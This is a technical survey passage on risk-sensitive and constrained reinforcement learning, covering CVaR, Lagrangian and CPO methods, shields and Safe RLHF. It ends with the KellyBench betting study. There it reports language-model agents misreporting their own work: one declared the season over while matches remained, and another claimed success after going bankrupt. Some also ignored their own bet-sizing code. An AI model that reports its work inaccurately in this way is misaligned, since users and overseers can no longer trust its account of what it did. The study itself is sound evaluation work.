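The entropic measure is useless for heavy-tailed losses, because it makes a business that faces them worth minus infinity to any risk-averse agent. CVaR stays finite as long as the average loss is finite.

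### Conditional value at risk

CVaR at level α is the average return over the worst share α of outcomes. Banking regulators use it, and so does much of the research on risk-averse learning. A general formula is

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(G)=\max_y\left\{y-\frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\left[(y-G)^+\right]\right\}$$

where (y − G)⁺ is the amount by which the return falls short of y, or zero if it doesn't. The best y is the α-quantile, the return that marks off the worst share α of outcomes. Finance calls this quantile the value at risk.

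Whether the agent prefers the gamble or a sure 80 points depends on the level. At 5 percent, the worst outcomes are the 1 percent in which the agent gets nothing and another 4 percent in which it gets 100. These average 80, so the two options tie. At 10 percent, the average is 90 and the agent gambles. At 1 percent, the average is zero and the agent refuses the gamble, however large the prize.

The gamble gives no reason to prefer one level over another, so the designer has to choose, just as with η. A level of 5 percent is at least easy to interpret, and it doesn't depend on the units. If the designer counted in tens of points, CVaR at 5 percent would still give a tie, but the entropic measure would switch at η = 0.52 instead of 0.052.

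CVaR can partly make up for a short horizon. On the delivery robot's direct route, a trip has a 99 percent chance of earning 90 points and otherwise earns nothing. At a CVaR level of 5 percent, this route is worth 72 points, so even a myopic robot takes the safe route, which is worth 80. At 10 percent, the direct route is worth 81 points, so the robot takes it through the crowd.

But if the chance of destruction is 1 in 10,000 per trip, the direct route is worth 89.8 points at the 5 percent level. A myopic robot takes it every time, and 63 percent of such robots are destroyed within 10,000 trips. To count risks that build up over many trips, the designer has to apply CVaR to the return of the whole run. With the original 1 percent risk per trip, the worst 5 percent of 100-trip runs on the direct route all end within six trips. They average 184 points, compared with 8,000 on the safe route.

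### Training on the worst runs

Tamar, Glassner and Mannor (2014), in *Optimizing the CVaR via Sampling*, showed how to improve a policy's CVaR by trial and error. The program runs the policy N times, finds the α-quantile q̂ of the returns and estimates the direction in which to change the policy's parameters θ:

$$\frac{1}{\alpha N}\sum_{i:\,G_i\le\hat q}\left(G_i-\hat q\right)\nabla_\theta\ln P_\theta(\tau_i)$$

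The last factor is the direction that makes run τᵢ more likely. The factor before it is negative for runs below the quantile, so the program makes these bad runs less likely, especially the worst ones.

If q̂ is not subtracted, the estimate can be wrong by any amount, because changing the policy also changes which runs count as the worst. The remaining bias shrinks in proportion to 1/√N. At low levels, the estimate is noisy because it uses few runs, such as 20 out of 400 at a level of 5 percent.

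Methods that plan backward from the end of a run, such as those based on the Bellman equation, need more information in the state. For a fixed y, the general formula requires the agent to minimize its average shortfall below y, which depends on all the reward it has collected. Nicole Bäuerle and Jonathan Ott showed in 2011 that this becomes an ordinary decision problem if the state includes the total reward so far. The agent is then scored only at the end, when it is penalized for any shortfall. The designer solves the problem for different values of y and keeps the best solution.

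An agent whose running total is safely above y gains nothing from further reward. One that has fallen too far behind to reach y minimizes its average shortfall, which is the same as maximizing its expected return, so it stops being cautious when a run is already going badly.

### Learning the whole distribution

Distributional reinforcement learning estimates the probability of every possible return instead of only the expected return. The program can store this estimate as, for example, a list of 51 values with a probability for each. It updates the list much as it would an average, by adding the new reward to the discounted returns possible from the next state. From the finished list, it can calculate the entropic value or CVaR at any level.

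Knowing the distribution of returns isn't enough to find the best policy. Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming*, show that without a record of past rewards, distributional planning can only solve problems that ordinary planning could already solve. They add "stock", a discounted running total of past rewards, and prove that the method can then maximize CVaR. One agent trained with stock learned to finish the video game Pong at whichever of several scores the researchers requested.

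An agent that chooses the action with the best CVaR at every step can miss both the best CVaR for the whole run and the best policy under a step-by-step version of CVaR. *A Simple Mixture Policy Parameterization for Improving Sample Efficiency of CVaR Optimization* (2024) recounts counterexamples by Shiau Hong Lim and Ilyas Malik in which this happens.

The shortcut can still work well in practice. Keramati, Tamkin and colleagues (2019), in *Being Optimistic to Be Conservative*, combined it with optimism about rarely tried actions, and their agent learned good policies quickly in simulations of diabetes and HIV treatment. Their program shifts some probability from an unfamiliar action's worst outcomes to the best possible outcome, so that the agent tries that action. They recommend the method for outcomes that are "undesirable but not catastrophic".

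### Blindness to success

A program that learns only from its worst runs may never learn from its good ones. In *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*, Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2022) call this "blindness to success" and prove that it can stop the program from learning altogether.

Suppose an untrained robot usually wanders until time runs out and scores −32. If the worst 25 percent of its returns are all −32, then at a level of 5 percent the quantile is −32 as well. Every run that counts has a return equal to the quantile, so every term in the estimate is zero and the policy doesn't change. If a share β of returns, larger than α, is stuck at the same lowest value, the probability that the program escapes within n updates is at most

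$$n\,e^{-2N(\beta-\alpha)^2}$$

With 400 runs per update, a level of 5 percent and β at 25 percent, the chance of escaping within a million updates is less than 1 in 10 million. Larger batches make escape less likely, because the estimated quantile becomes more accurate.

Greenberg and colleagues tested this in a maze where reaching the goal earns 16 points and each step subtracts one point, up to a total of 32. In 20 percent of episodes, a guard watches the short path and takes an average of 32 points from an agent that uses it. The long path has the better CVaR at 5 percent, despite its lower average score. The standard CVaR program took the long path in up to half of its training episodes, but none of those episodes was among the worst 5 percent, so the program learned nothing from them and failed to solve the maze.

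Their remedy has two parts. Training starts with the level at 100 percent, so that every run counts, and gradually lowers it to the target. A second program learns which conditions are dangerous, makes them more common in training, and uses importance sampling to correct for the change. In the maze, gradual lowering alone led the agent to the short path, and oversampling danger alone left it as blind as before. The agent learned the long path only when the two were combined.

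In a driving simulation, the agent followed a car that braked hard in about 4 percent of episodes. At a level of 1 percent, the combined method reduced the CVaR cost by 28 percent compared with the other methods, and it avoided the rare accidents that an agent trained on average return had. The standard CVaR program did worse than the agent trained on average return, even on CVaR. In a third test, agents rented servers to handle user requests. The standard program kept eight servers running at all times, while the combined method ran five and added more when demand surged.

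The remedy requires some control over the training conditions, which is rarely possible outside a simulator.

Luo and Delage (2026), in *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients*, removed this requirement by maximizing a mixture of CVaR and the quantiles below level α. CVaR is the average of all those quantiles, so the goal stays the same. Quantiles have their own Bellman equation, which lets a program learn them from every step of every run, including the successful ones.

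The first test was a maze where one square on the short path gives a random reward with a standard deviation of 30 points. With only 20 runs per update and a level of 10 percent, the standard program learned from just two runs per update and failed. The new method quickly settled on the long, safe path. A 2025 method that uses every run but caps each run's return at the target quantile also reached the goal, but did not always take the safe path. In a simulated moon landing where one side of the landing area added random rewards, only the new method learned to land almost always on the other side.

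These results show that an agent can learn caution from ordinary experience. However, the hazards were random rewards that an agent received whenever it entered a certain area, not rare and permanent losses. Luo and Delage also leave open whether their quantile updates always converge to the best policy.

### Plans that the agent later abandons

An agent that maximizes CVaR may plan one action and later prefer another. Suppose a robot that maximizes CVaR at the 2 percent level gets a sure 100 points on 9 days out of 10. On the tenth, it chooses between the gamble and a sure 80 points.

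In the morning, before the robot knows which kind of day it is, a plan to gamble has a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting nothing. The worst 2 percent of days average 95 points under that plan, compared with 80 under a plan to take the sure reward, so the robot plans to gamble. When it faces the choice, the chance of getting nothing is 1 in 100 and the worst 2 percent of outcomes average 50 points, so it prefers the sure 80.

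This is called time inconsistency. The robot could still follow its morning plan, but then it would act against its current assessment of the risk. The entropic measure without discounting avoids this conflict because its Bellman equation gives the same ranking in the morning and at the moment of choice.

Ruszczyński and Zhang (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Markov Risk Measures and Multipattern Risk Approximation*, define a consistent measure as follows. If two plans cost the same today and one is no riskier from tomorrow on, it must be no riskier today. Under a few standard conditions, a measure with this property must be nested, which means that it applies a one-step risk measure again at every step:

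$$V(s)=\max_a\left\{r+\rho\left(V(s')\right)\right\}$$

With nested CVaR at 2 percent, the robot values the gamble at 50 points when it faces the choice. In the morning, it treats that value as one possible outcome, takes the worst 2 percent again and values the plan to gamble at 50. It therefore plans to take the sure 80, and does so when it faces the choice.

The drawback of a nested measure is that its value no longer describes the actual returns. The morning plan to gamble has a 99.9 percent chance of 100 points, but its value is 95 if a single random event decides the outcome and 50 if the same odds unfold in two stages. Marthe and colleagues say this makes nested measures hard to interpret, and that they are usually a poor approximation to the original measure.

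Nesting can also make an agent far too cautious. In a series of 100 of the original gambles, where a failure loses only that round's points, nested CVaR at 5 percent values each gamble at 80 points and the whole series at 8,000. But the worst 5 percent of complete series average about 9,655 points.

Ruszczyński and Zhang use a milder one-step measure that is easier to learn. The program repeatedly draws N possible next states and averages the values of the worst state from each draw. With N = 2, the original gamble is worth 98 points, and the agent prefers the sure 80 only once N reaches 23. Their upper bound on the total loss during learning contains the factor N to the power H − 1, where H is the number of steps. For 20 steps, this factor is more than 500,000 even with N = 2. The actual loss may be smaller, but the bound doesn't guarantee that the method can learn long tasks in a reasonable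 time.

### A faulty shortcut for CVaR

Tracking the running total can require an enormous number of states. In 2015, Yinlam Chow and colleagues proposed tracking a risk level between 0 and 1 instead. They based the idea on a correct formula for evaluating a fixed policy. The formula splits the CVaR of a whole run into CVaRs at later states, each with its own risk level. Many researchers adopted the method, including some who worked on motion planning for automated vehicles.

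Hau, Delage and colleagues (2023) proved in *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* that the decomposition can fail when the dynamic program also has to choose the policy. Their counterexample uses CVaR at 50 percent and has two equally likely starting states. In the first, the agent chooses between getting zero for certain and a gamble with a 40 percent chance of losing 50 and a 60 percent chance of gaining 100. In the second, it always gets 10.

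If the agent takes the sure zero, the worst half of outcomes averages 0. If it gambles, that half consists of a 20 percent chance of losing 50 and a 30 percent chance of gaining 10, for an average of −14. The best possible CVaR is therefore 0, but the shortcut gives 4, which no policy can achieve. The shortcut also rates the two actions as equally good, so a program using it could choose the gamble, whose actual CVaR is −14.

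The shortcut does two steps in the wrong order. The correct formula first fixes the policy, then finds the weights on later states that make it look worst. The shortcut fixes the weights first, then lets the agent choose its best response to them. Using a finer grid of risk levels doesn't correct this error. Hau and colleagues confirm that the formula still works for evaluating a fixed policy, that a similar method is correct for single quantiles, and that methods using the running total are unaffected.

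### Choosing the degree of caution

Some researchers use the entropic measure, which is easy to optimize, to approximate CVaR, which is easy to interpret. For any η and α, the entropic value plus (ln α)/η is a lower bound on the CVaR at level α. The highest of these bounds over all η is the entropic value at risk.

This bound can be far below the true CVaR. For the original gamble at a level of 5 percent, the bound is 23 points, while the true CVaR is 80. An agent that maximized the bound would choose a guaranteed 30 points over the gamble. Marthe and colleagues note that bounds of this kind are more accurate when extreme returns are very unlikely.

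They propose computing the best entropic policy for every value of η. This is feasible because a small change in η usually leaves the best policy unchanged, so there are only finitely many policies to find. In randomly generated problems, each time the best policy changes as η varies, it changes in just one state at one time step. For the original choice, the best policy is to gamble when η is below 0.052 and take the sure 80 when it is above.

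A designer can then compare the policies by their actual CVaR or by their chance of falling below a minimum return, instead of guessing a value of η. Marthe and colleagues obtained good approximations this way in an inventory problem, where a shop decides how much stock to order. The method needs a complete model of the task, and a disaster missing from the model gets no weight, however risk-averse the agent is.

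## Constrained learning: setting a limit on danger

A designer who uses a risk measure has to choose how cautious the agent should be and then find out how often it is ruined. Many designers would rather set the acceptable chance of ruin first. They might allow a delivery robot at most a 5 percent chance of destruction over its next 100 trips, and let it earn as many points as it can within that limit.

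### A limit on the probability of ruin

The standard framework for this is the constrained Markov decision process. The agent receives a cost as well as a reward at each step. It looks for the policy with the highest expected return among those whose expected total cost is at most a limit d:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[R_1+\gamma R_2+\cdots\right]\quad\text{subject to}\quad\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[C_1+C_2+\cdots\right]\le d$$

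A problem can have several costs, each with its own limit. Eitan Altman's 1999 book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* sets out the theory. Its publisher, Routledge, gives the example of a controller that has to keep delays and losses low while maximizing throughput.

With the right choice of cost, the limit applies directly to ruin. Geibel and Wysotzki (2011), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints*, charge the agent 1 when it comes to ruin and nothing at any other step. Ruin can happen only once, so the total cost of a run is 1 if the run ends in ruin and 0 if it doesn't. The expected total cost is therefore

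$$1\times P(\text{ruin})+0\times P(\text{no ruin})=P(\text{ruin})$$

A limit of 0.05 then caps the chance of ruin at 5 percent, provided the costs are undiscounted. Geibel and Wysotzki had in mind a chemical plant that might explode. They thought it inappropriate to subtract the cost of an explosion from the plant's yield when human lives are at stake.

Suppose the delivery robot has 100 trips to make and doesn't discount its points. Without a limit on risk, it takes the direct route on the last 11 trips, at a total risk of about 10 percent. A limit of 5 percent allows five direct trips, with a total risk of 4.9 percent. The robot saves them for the end, when it has the fewest deliveries left to lose. To use the remaining 0.1 percentage points, it also takes the direct route on the sixth-to-last trip about one time in ten. An ordinary Markov decision process always has a best policy without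 such randomness, but a constrained one may not.

### Finding the price of ruin

The most common way to train an agent under a limit is the Lagrangian method, which puts a price λ on the cost. This price is called the multiplier. The program looks for the policy that maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\text{return}\right]-\lambda\left(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\text{total cost}\right]-d\right)$$

and adjusts the price as it goes, by alternating between two updates. The policy update holds λ fixed and improves the policy by ordinary reinforcement learning, with λ times the cost subtracted from the reward. The multiplier update then compares the policy's cost with the limit:

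$$\lambda\leftarrow\max\left\{0,\ \lambda+\alpha\left(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\text{total cost}\right]-d\right)\right\}$$

Here α is a step size. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) explains that the penalty weight rises while the agent violates the limit and falls while the agent is within it, so that training can then focus on the return.

Suppose the delivery robot's program starts with a penalty on risk of zero and a step size of 2,000, and finds the exact best policy at each penalty. The first policy has a risk of 10.5 percent. That is 5.5 percentage points above the limit, so the penalty rises to 109 points. The robot then makes 10 direct trips instead of 11, and the penalty rises again, to 200. After 11 updates it passes 498 points, above which five direct trips are better than six. From then on the penalty stays near 498, and the robot makes six direct trips after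 about one update in ten and five after the others. The average risk over these updates is 5 percent, but a designer who stops training when the robot is making six direct trips gets a policy with a risk of 5.9 percent.

A larger step size makes the method unstable. With a step size of 100,000, the penalty jumps from zero to 5,466 points, and the robot stops using the direct route. The penalty then drops to 466, and the robot makes six direct trips. Next, the penalty rises to 1,318, and the robot makes none. Finally, the penalty falls back to zero, the robot makes 11 direct trips, and the cycle repeats forever.

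Real programs also have to estimate the risk of ruin from a limited number of runs. If the true risk is exactly at a limit of 1 percent, a batch of 20 runs has an 82 percent chance of containing no ruin. The penalty for ruin falls after each batch without ruin and jumps after each batch with it.

A common remedy is a PID controller, borrowed from engineering, which responds to the size of the current violation, its accumulated total and how fast it is changing. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how this dampens the swings. But in a simulated car task, *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) found violation rates from 51 to 99.8 percent, depending on how strongly the controller was set to respond to the rate of change.

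Geibel and Wysotzki's program first learns the policy with the lowest risk, then gives the reward more and more weight until the risk exceeds the limit. They tested it on a small grid with dangerous squares along two edges and a risk limit of 13 percent from every starting square. The policy that ignored risk exceeded the limit on two squares, while their program found one that met it everywhere. Because the program starts with the lowest-risk policy, it also shows immediately whether any policy can meet the limit. If none can, the Lagrangian method keeps increasing the weight on the constraint forever, and the agent ends up ignoring the reward.

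### Constrained policy optimization

Under the Lagrangian method, only the final policy is supposed to meet the limit. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) introduced CPO, a method meant to keep every policy within the limit during training. CPO runs the current policy and estimates how small changes would affect its return and its cost. It considers only policies whose action probabilities are close to the current ones, and picks the one with the highest predicted return among those whose predicted cost is within the limit. If no nearby policy meets the limit, CPO ignores the return and takes the step that reduces the cost most.

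The predictions can be wrong, so Achiam and colleagues proved a bound on the cost of the next policy:

$$d+\frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

The number δ limits how far the policy can move in one update. The number ε is the largest change in expected cost, in any state, from taking one action from the new policy and then following the old one. With a discount factor of 0.99 and δ at 0.01, the bound is 1,400ε above the limit. If ε is 0.001, the bound exceeds the limit by 1.4. Since a probability can't exceed 1, this bound doesn't restrict the probability of ruin.

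In simulated tasks such as running in a circle without leaving a safe strip, CPO kept the cost close to the limit, which is much better than its bound guarantees. The Lagrangian method usually met the limit by the end of training but violated it along the way. A four-legged robot trained with this method stayed roughly within its limit until it learned to run, and then its cost rose faster than the method increased the penalty. Starting with a very high penalty prevented violations in simpler tasks, but it could greatly reduce the return.

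Achiam and colleagues also tried fixed penalties on the four-legged robot. With a penalty weight of 1, it incurred enormous costs. With a weight of 5, it never learned to earn any reward. If the designer sets a limit instead, they don't have to find the right weight in between.

### Return and violations in recent tests

*CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) compared seven constrained methods with ordinary PPO on eight simulated robot tasks, each at three levels of difficulty. The tasks included reaching goals without entering hazard zones and running without exceeding a speed limit. A policy counted as safe if its average cost per episode was below 25.

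| Method | How it treats the cost | Share of settings where it was safe | Settings where it had the best safe return |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Ignores it | 12% | 2 |
| PPOCost | Subtracts it from the reward | 50% | 1 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | Adjusts a price | 96% | 2 |
| PPO-PID | Adjusts a price with a PID controller | 79% | 1 |
| PPO-Sauté | Tracks the remaining budget | 25% | 1 |
| P3O | Raises a penalty after violations | 71% | 8 |
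| FOCOPS | Restricts each policy update | 83% | 6 |
| CRPO | Alternates between return and cost | 58% | 3 |

The plain Lagrangian method was the most reliable, but it rarely had the best return. These rankings depend on tuning. On a task where the robot pushes a block, changing one general PPO setting raised the returns of three methods from around 30 to about 81, which put them ahead of FOCOPS.

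The final results also don't show what happened during training. Tomilin and colleagues tracked four methods throughout. On the task of running below a speed limit, all four were safe at the end, but three had exceeded the limit earlier. P3O's average overshoot there was larger than the entire cost budget. *SteinGate* (2026) likewise found frequent violations during training for Lagrangian methods and for CPO. Such violations are acceptable in a simulator but not for a robot learning on a real street.

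Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025), in *SB-TRPO*, argue that a positive limit makes no sense when any violation would be a catastrophe. They set the limit to zero and measured the share of episodes without violations. On two tasks where a robot drives to goals among hazards, PPO-Lagrangian had no violations in 45 and 47 percent of episodes. CPO had none in 82 and 86 percent, but its average reward was negative on both tasks, and on five of the seven tasks overall. Their own method had none in 66 and 68 percent, and its reward was positive on both tasks.

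CPO's poor returns come from how it reduces cost. Suppose a robot can enter a room where one action earns a reward and another may cause an accident. An untrained robot sometimes picks the wrong action, and the quickest way to lower its cost is to stop entering the room. It then may never learn to go in and choose the harmless action. Wagner and colleagues avoid this by requiring each update to achieve only a fraction of the largest possible cost reduction, which leaves room to improve the return. The Lagrangian method has a different problem when the cost limit is zero. The cost can't be below the limit, so the weight on cost can only rise.

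*Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (2026) reports a better result on a similar driving task, though the limit was not zero. Its method violated the constraint in 0.48 percent of episodes, with a return of 28.6. A competing method had a higher return, 30.7, but violated the constraint in 6.56 percent of episodes. If every violation were fatal, even the safer robot would have a 38 percent chance of being destroyed within 100 episodes.

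### Limits that permit ruin

An agent can meet its limit and still be almost certain to come to ruin eventually. One reason is that designers usually set the limit for a single episode. A 1 percent risk per episode becomes a 63 percent risk over 100 episodes. To keep the total risk over those 100 episodes at 1 percent, the limit would have to be 0.01 percent per episode. Confirming that an agent meets this limit would take about 30,000 test episodes without a failure, by the rule of three.

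Discounting is another reason. Most research in this field discounts costs as well as rewards. With a discount factor of 0.99, ruin at step 500 adds only

$$0.99^{500}\approx 0.007$$

to the cost, or 0.7 percent of an immediate ruin. A policy that is certain to end in ruin at step 500 therefore meets a limit of 1 percent. So does a policy with a risk of 1 in 10,000 at every step forever, although its ruin is also certain.

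*Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (2021) proves that the discounted cost equals the probability of ruin by a given step, averaged over all steps with weights that shrink by the discount factor at each step. With a discount factor of 0.99, a limit on this cost therefore limits the chance of ruin before a random stopping time that is on average about 100 steps away.

A designer who has to discount can compensate with a stricter limit. Any ruin within T steps adds at least γ^T to the discounted cost. With γ = 0.99, keeping that cost below 0.0066 percent therefore keeps the risk of ruin over 500 steps below 1 percent. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a correction of this kind and notes that it makes the constraint more conservative. The agent may then have to refuse nearly all early risk, because early ruin is barely discounted.

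Removing the discount works only over a fixed period. If every action carries at least some fixed risk of ruin, ruin is certain over unlimited time, so no policy can meet a limit below 100 percent.

The limit also applies to an average, which can hide recklessness. Suppose a robot can choose among three policies each day.

| Policy | Average points | Risk of ruin |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 80 | 0% |
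| Careful | 83 | 1% |
| Bold | 120 | 10% |

With a limit of 1 percent, the careful policy is allowed and earns 83 points. But a robot can earn 84 points with the same average risk by following the bold policy one day in ten and the safe policy on the other days. So the best policy under the limit exposes people to a 10 percent risk on some days. Averaging over a safe town and a dangerous city can hide the city's risk in the same way.

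Finally, the limit covers only what the cost function measures. A trading agent whose cost function covers only the present quarter can still sell insurance against a later crash. If a hazard never appears in training, the program estimates its cost as zero, so the penalty for risking ruin also falls to zero.

### Limits on harmful answers

In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) applied the same method to language models. They asked people to compare pairs of answers twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. They used these judgments to train a reward model that scores helpfulness and a cost model that scores harm, positive for harmful answers and negative for harmless ones. They then trained a language model with the Lagrangian method to maximize the reward while limiting the cost. After three rounds, human evaluators judged the model both more helpful and less harmful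 than before.

Dai and colleagues wanted to require a cost of at most zero for every answer. Because this was difficult to guarantee, they limited the average cost instead. Harmless answers can then offset a harmful one. If 99 answers have a cost of −1 and one has a cost of 50, the average is −0.49. They also added an adjustable margin, which makes the limit stricter but doesn't remove the problem.

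Later methods try to make the limit more reliable. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) trains the model under a deliberately pessimistic limit, then tests it using an upper confidence bound on its average harm. This addresses error in estimating the average, but harmless answers can still offset harmful ones.

Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, compare the whole range of costs with that of a reference model, because an average can miss rare catastrophic answers. Ideally, the new model would be no more likely than the reference model to exceed any given cost. In practice, they train it to achieve a minimum total improvement, which they calculate as

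$$\int_0^1\left(Q_{\text{ref}}(q)-Q_{\text{new}}(q)\right)^+dq$$

Here Q(q) is the cost that a share q of a model's answers stays below, and the plus sign replaces negative differences with zero. The formula therefore counts reductions in cost but doesn't subtract increases. A model that lowered the cost of its mildest 99 percent of answers by 1 and raised the cost of the worst 1 percent by 50 would score an improvement of 0.99. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that the measure alone doesn't prove the new model is safer throughout. They also offer a version that gives the worst answers more weight. In their tests, the method made answers less harmful than Safe RLHF did, with similar helpfulness.

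Some methods change how the model meets the limit. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026), for example, leaves the model unchanged and balances reward against cost while the model writes each answer.

All of these methods score single answers, so they don't track danger that builds up over a series of actions. The cost model also reflects only the harms people were asked to look for, which in Safe RLHF were 14 predefined categories.

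### Budgets and limits in every state

Averages are also a poor guide when costs build up gradually. An average of 10 dents per run could mean 10 dents every time, or 1,000 dents in one run out of 100. A chance constraint rules out the second case by limiting the probability that the total cost exceeds a budget d:

$$P\left(C_1+C_2+\cdots>d\right)\le\delta$$

*Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* (2026) lets the policy depend on what has happened so far in the run, because a robot with nine dents may need to act differently from one with none. If ruin has a cost of 1, nothing else has a cost, and the budget is zero, a chance constraint is the same as a limit on the probability of ruin.

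*Saute RL* (2022) makes the history available by including the remaining budget in the state. The budget starts at d, and each cost reduces it:

$$z_{t+1}=z_t-C_t$$

The agent receives a severe penalty if z falls below zero. In theory, the best policy then stays within the budget in every run, not just on average. Training runs can start with different budgets, so one agent learns to work with any of them.

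This guarantee applies to the ideal policy and may not hold for the one a program finds. In tests by Tomilin and colleagues, the Sauté agent was safe in only a quarter of the settings. The method also doesn't prevent violations during training, although *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration* (2022) reduces them by adjusting the budget as the agent learns.

A budget gives no warning of ruin caused by a single event, because the counter doesn't change until the event has happened. The designer can fix this by counting each risk the agent takes against the budget. If every trip through the crowd counts as 0.01, a budget of 0.05 allows five trips, and the total risk can't exceed 5 percent. But the designer has to know the risks. If the true risk per trip is 2 percent, the same budget allows a total risk of almost 10 percent.

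The agent may also use up whatever a limit allows. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) trains agents with the remaining budget in their state and a separate penalty weight for each starting budget. It shows that when training settles on a positive, uncapped weight, the agent overspends exactly as often as the designer permits.

A state-wise limit applies to the expected future cost from every state, not just from the start of the run. It rules out some reckless behavior that a limit on the average would allow. If the bold policy takes a robot into a district where it has a 10 percent chance of being destroyed, it exceeds a 1 percent limit on arrival, however rarely it goes there. But if the whole 10 percent risk comes from a single action, a robot that takes this action one time in ten has only a 1 percent risk before it chooses,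 so it still meets the limit. To prevent that, the designer has to limit the risk of each action separately.

Training under a state-wise limit requires a penalty weight for every state, usually from a neural network. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* explains that such a network makes oscillation worse, partly because it can wrongly raise the weight in safe areas near a hazard. It proposes adding a term that responds to violations immediately. A state-wise limit can also be impossible to meet. For example, a car already skidding toward a wall may have no safe action left.

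### Shields and reachability

Neither the Lagrangian method nor CPO guarantees that a trained neural network will avoid ruin, and Wagner and colleagues recommend adding safeguards when the agent is in use. One safeguard is a shield, a program that checks each action before the agent carries it out and replaces any that could be unsafe. For a trading agent that can afford to pay out on 10 insurance contracts, a simple shield would block the sale of an eleventh.

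A shield can protect the agent while it is still learning, because it blocks dangerous actions regardless of what the policy selects. To do this, it must predict what each action will do. Wagner and colleagues note that shields typically require accurate models and can take a lot of computation. The shield also needs a safe action to substitute. If a car is already moving too fast to stop, for example, blocking every action that leads directly to a crash won't help.

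Reachability analysis finds the states from which the agent can still avoid ruin. In its strictest form, it starts with the set S₀ of all states that are not ruin and repeatedly removes those with no safe action:

$$S_{k+1}=\left\{s\in S_k:\ \text{some action in } s \text{ leads only to states in } S_k\right\}$$

When no more states drop out, the agent can stay in the remaining set forever. A shield that allows only actions certain to keep the agent in this set always leaves it at least one safe action.

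Suppose the can-collecting robot uses one unit of charge for every square it moves and can recharge only at its dock. Ruin means running out of charge away from the dock. The first round removes states where the robot has one unit left and is two or more squares away, because even a step toward the dock leaves it stranded. The next round removes states where it has two units left and is three or more squares away. When the rounds are finished, the remaining states are those where the charge at least equals the distance from the dock. The shield then blocks any move that would leave the robot with less charge than it needs to return.

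The calculation becomes impractical when the state has many parts. Ten measurements with 100 possible values each give 10²⁰ states, so designers of complex robots have to simplify the model or approximate the safe set.

The strict form also fails if every action carries some risk, however small, because it then removes every state. The designer can instead calculate the lowest achievable probability of ruin from each state and limit that. The lowest probability ρ satisfies

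$$\rho(s)=\min_a\ \sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,\rho(s')$$

with ρ equal to 1 at ruin and 0 once the agent is permanently safe. But a shield that checks each action separately can still let small risks add up, so it has to keep track of the total risk as well.

All these guarantees depend on the model. If cold weather sometimes makes the can-collecting robot use two units of charge per square, the robot can obey its shield and still run out of power. A designer who knows about the cold can require twice as much charge for the return trip, but the robot then can't work as far from its dock.

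## What language-model agents do with money at stake

The robots and trading agents in the earlier examples pursue an objective that a designer wrote down. Several things shape how a language model handles money. Its developers train it to predict text, most of it written by people, then reward it for answers that raters like and for completing tasks. A user then tells it in words what to do with the money. If the agent goes bankrupt, any of these could be the reason, or it could be bad at the task.

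### A season of football bets

The most detailed evidence comes from *KellyBench* (Grady, Parker and colleagues, 2026), which had language models bet on matches throughout the 2023–24 English Premier League season. On each of 120 matchdays, the agent sees the fixtures and real bookmakers' odds. It can bet on either team, on a draw, or on whether a match will have more than 2.5 goals. It can also write and run its own forecasting programs, using match records from 1993 onward and player statistics from 2008. It has to place at least one bet every matchday, which can be as small as a penny.

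The reward after each matchday is the change in the logarithm of the bankroll, so a bankrupt run scores minus infinity. Grady and colleagues used this reward to score the models, not to train them. They instructed the models to maximize the long-term growth of the bankroll.

| Model | Average return | Best run | Worst run | Bankrupt runs, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −7.9% | +34.1% | −32.9% | 0 |
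| Claude Opus 4.6 | −11.2% | +21.5% | −44.7% | 0 |
| GLM-5 | −51.6% | −14.3% | −100% | 1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −66.0% | +33.7% | −100% | 3 |
| Kimi K2.5 | −89.6% | −77.7% | −100% | 2 |

Only 3 of the 25 runs made money, and 6 lost everything. The ranking is rough because each model had only five runs, all covering a single season, and the difference between the top two models is not statistically significant.

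The task is also hard. The bookmakers' margin was about 5.3 percent, and their odds could reflect late news, such as an injury, that the agents didn't have. A person with two years' experience of football forecasting had a week to prepare and made 5.1 percent on 39 bets. A machine-learning researcher who was new to betting lost 4.3 percent.

### Kelly code that never ran

Nearly every model discussed the Kelly rule in its reasoning, but many did not follow it when betting. In 7 of the 25 runs, the agent wrote code for the rule but never used it. In 9 runs, the agent followed no principled rule for sizing its bets.

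In one run, Kimi K2.5 wrote a correct function to stake a quarter of the Kelly fraction, but never used it because it sent about 50 badly formatted commands in a row. One garbled command then staked 98 percent of the bankroll on a match between Burnley and Luton. The agent had been about 16 percent ahead for the season, but that bet ended the run. In another run, Kimi K2.5 calculated a Kelly stake for its last bet but staked everything instead.

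Other agents lost track of what they were doing. In 8 runs, the agent declared the season over while matches remained, and in one of those runs it did so 39 times. In three documents from one run, GLM-5 correctly blamed its losses on two errors, always estimating a 25 percent chance of a draw and overrating home teams, but it corrected neither. After one of its bankruptcies, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote that it had "successfully met the system's objective".

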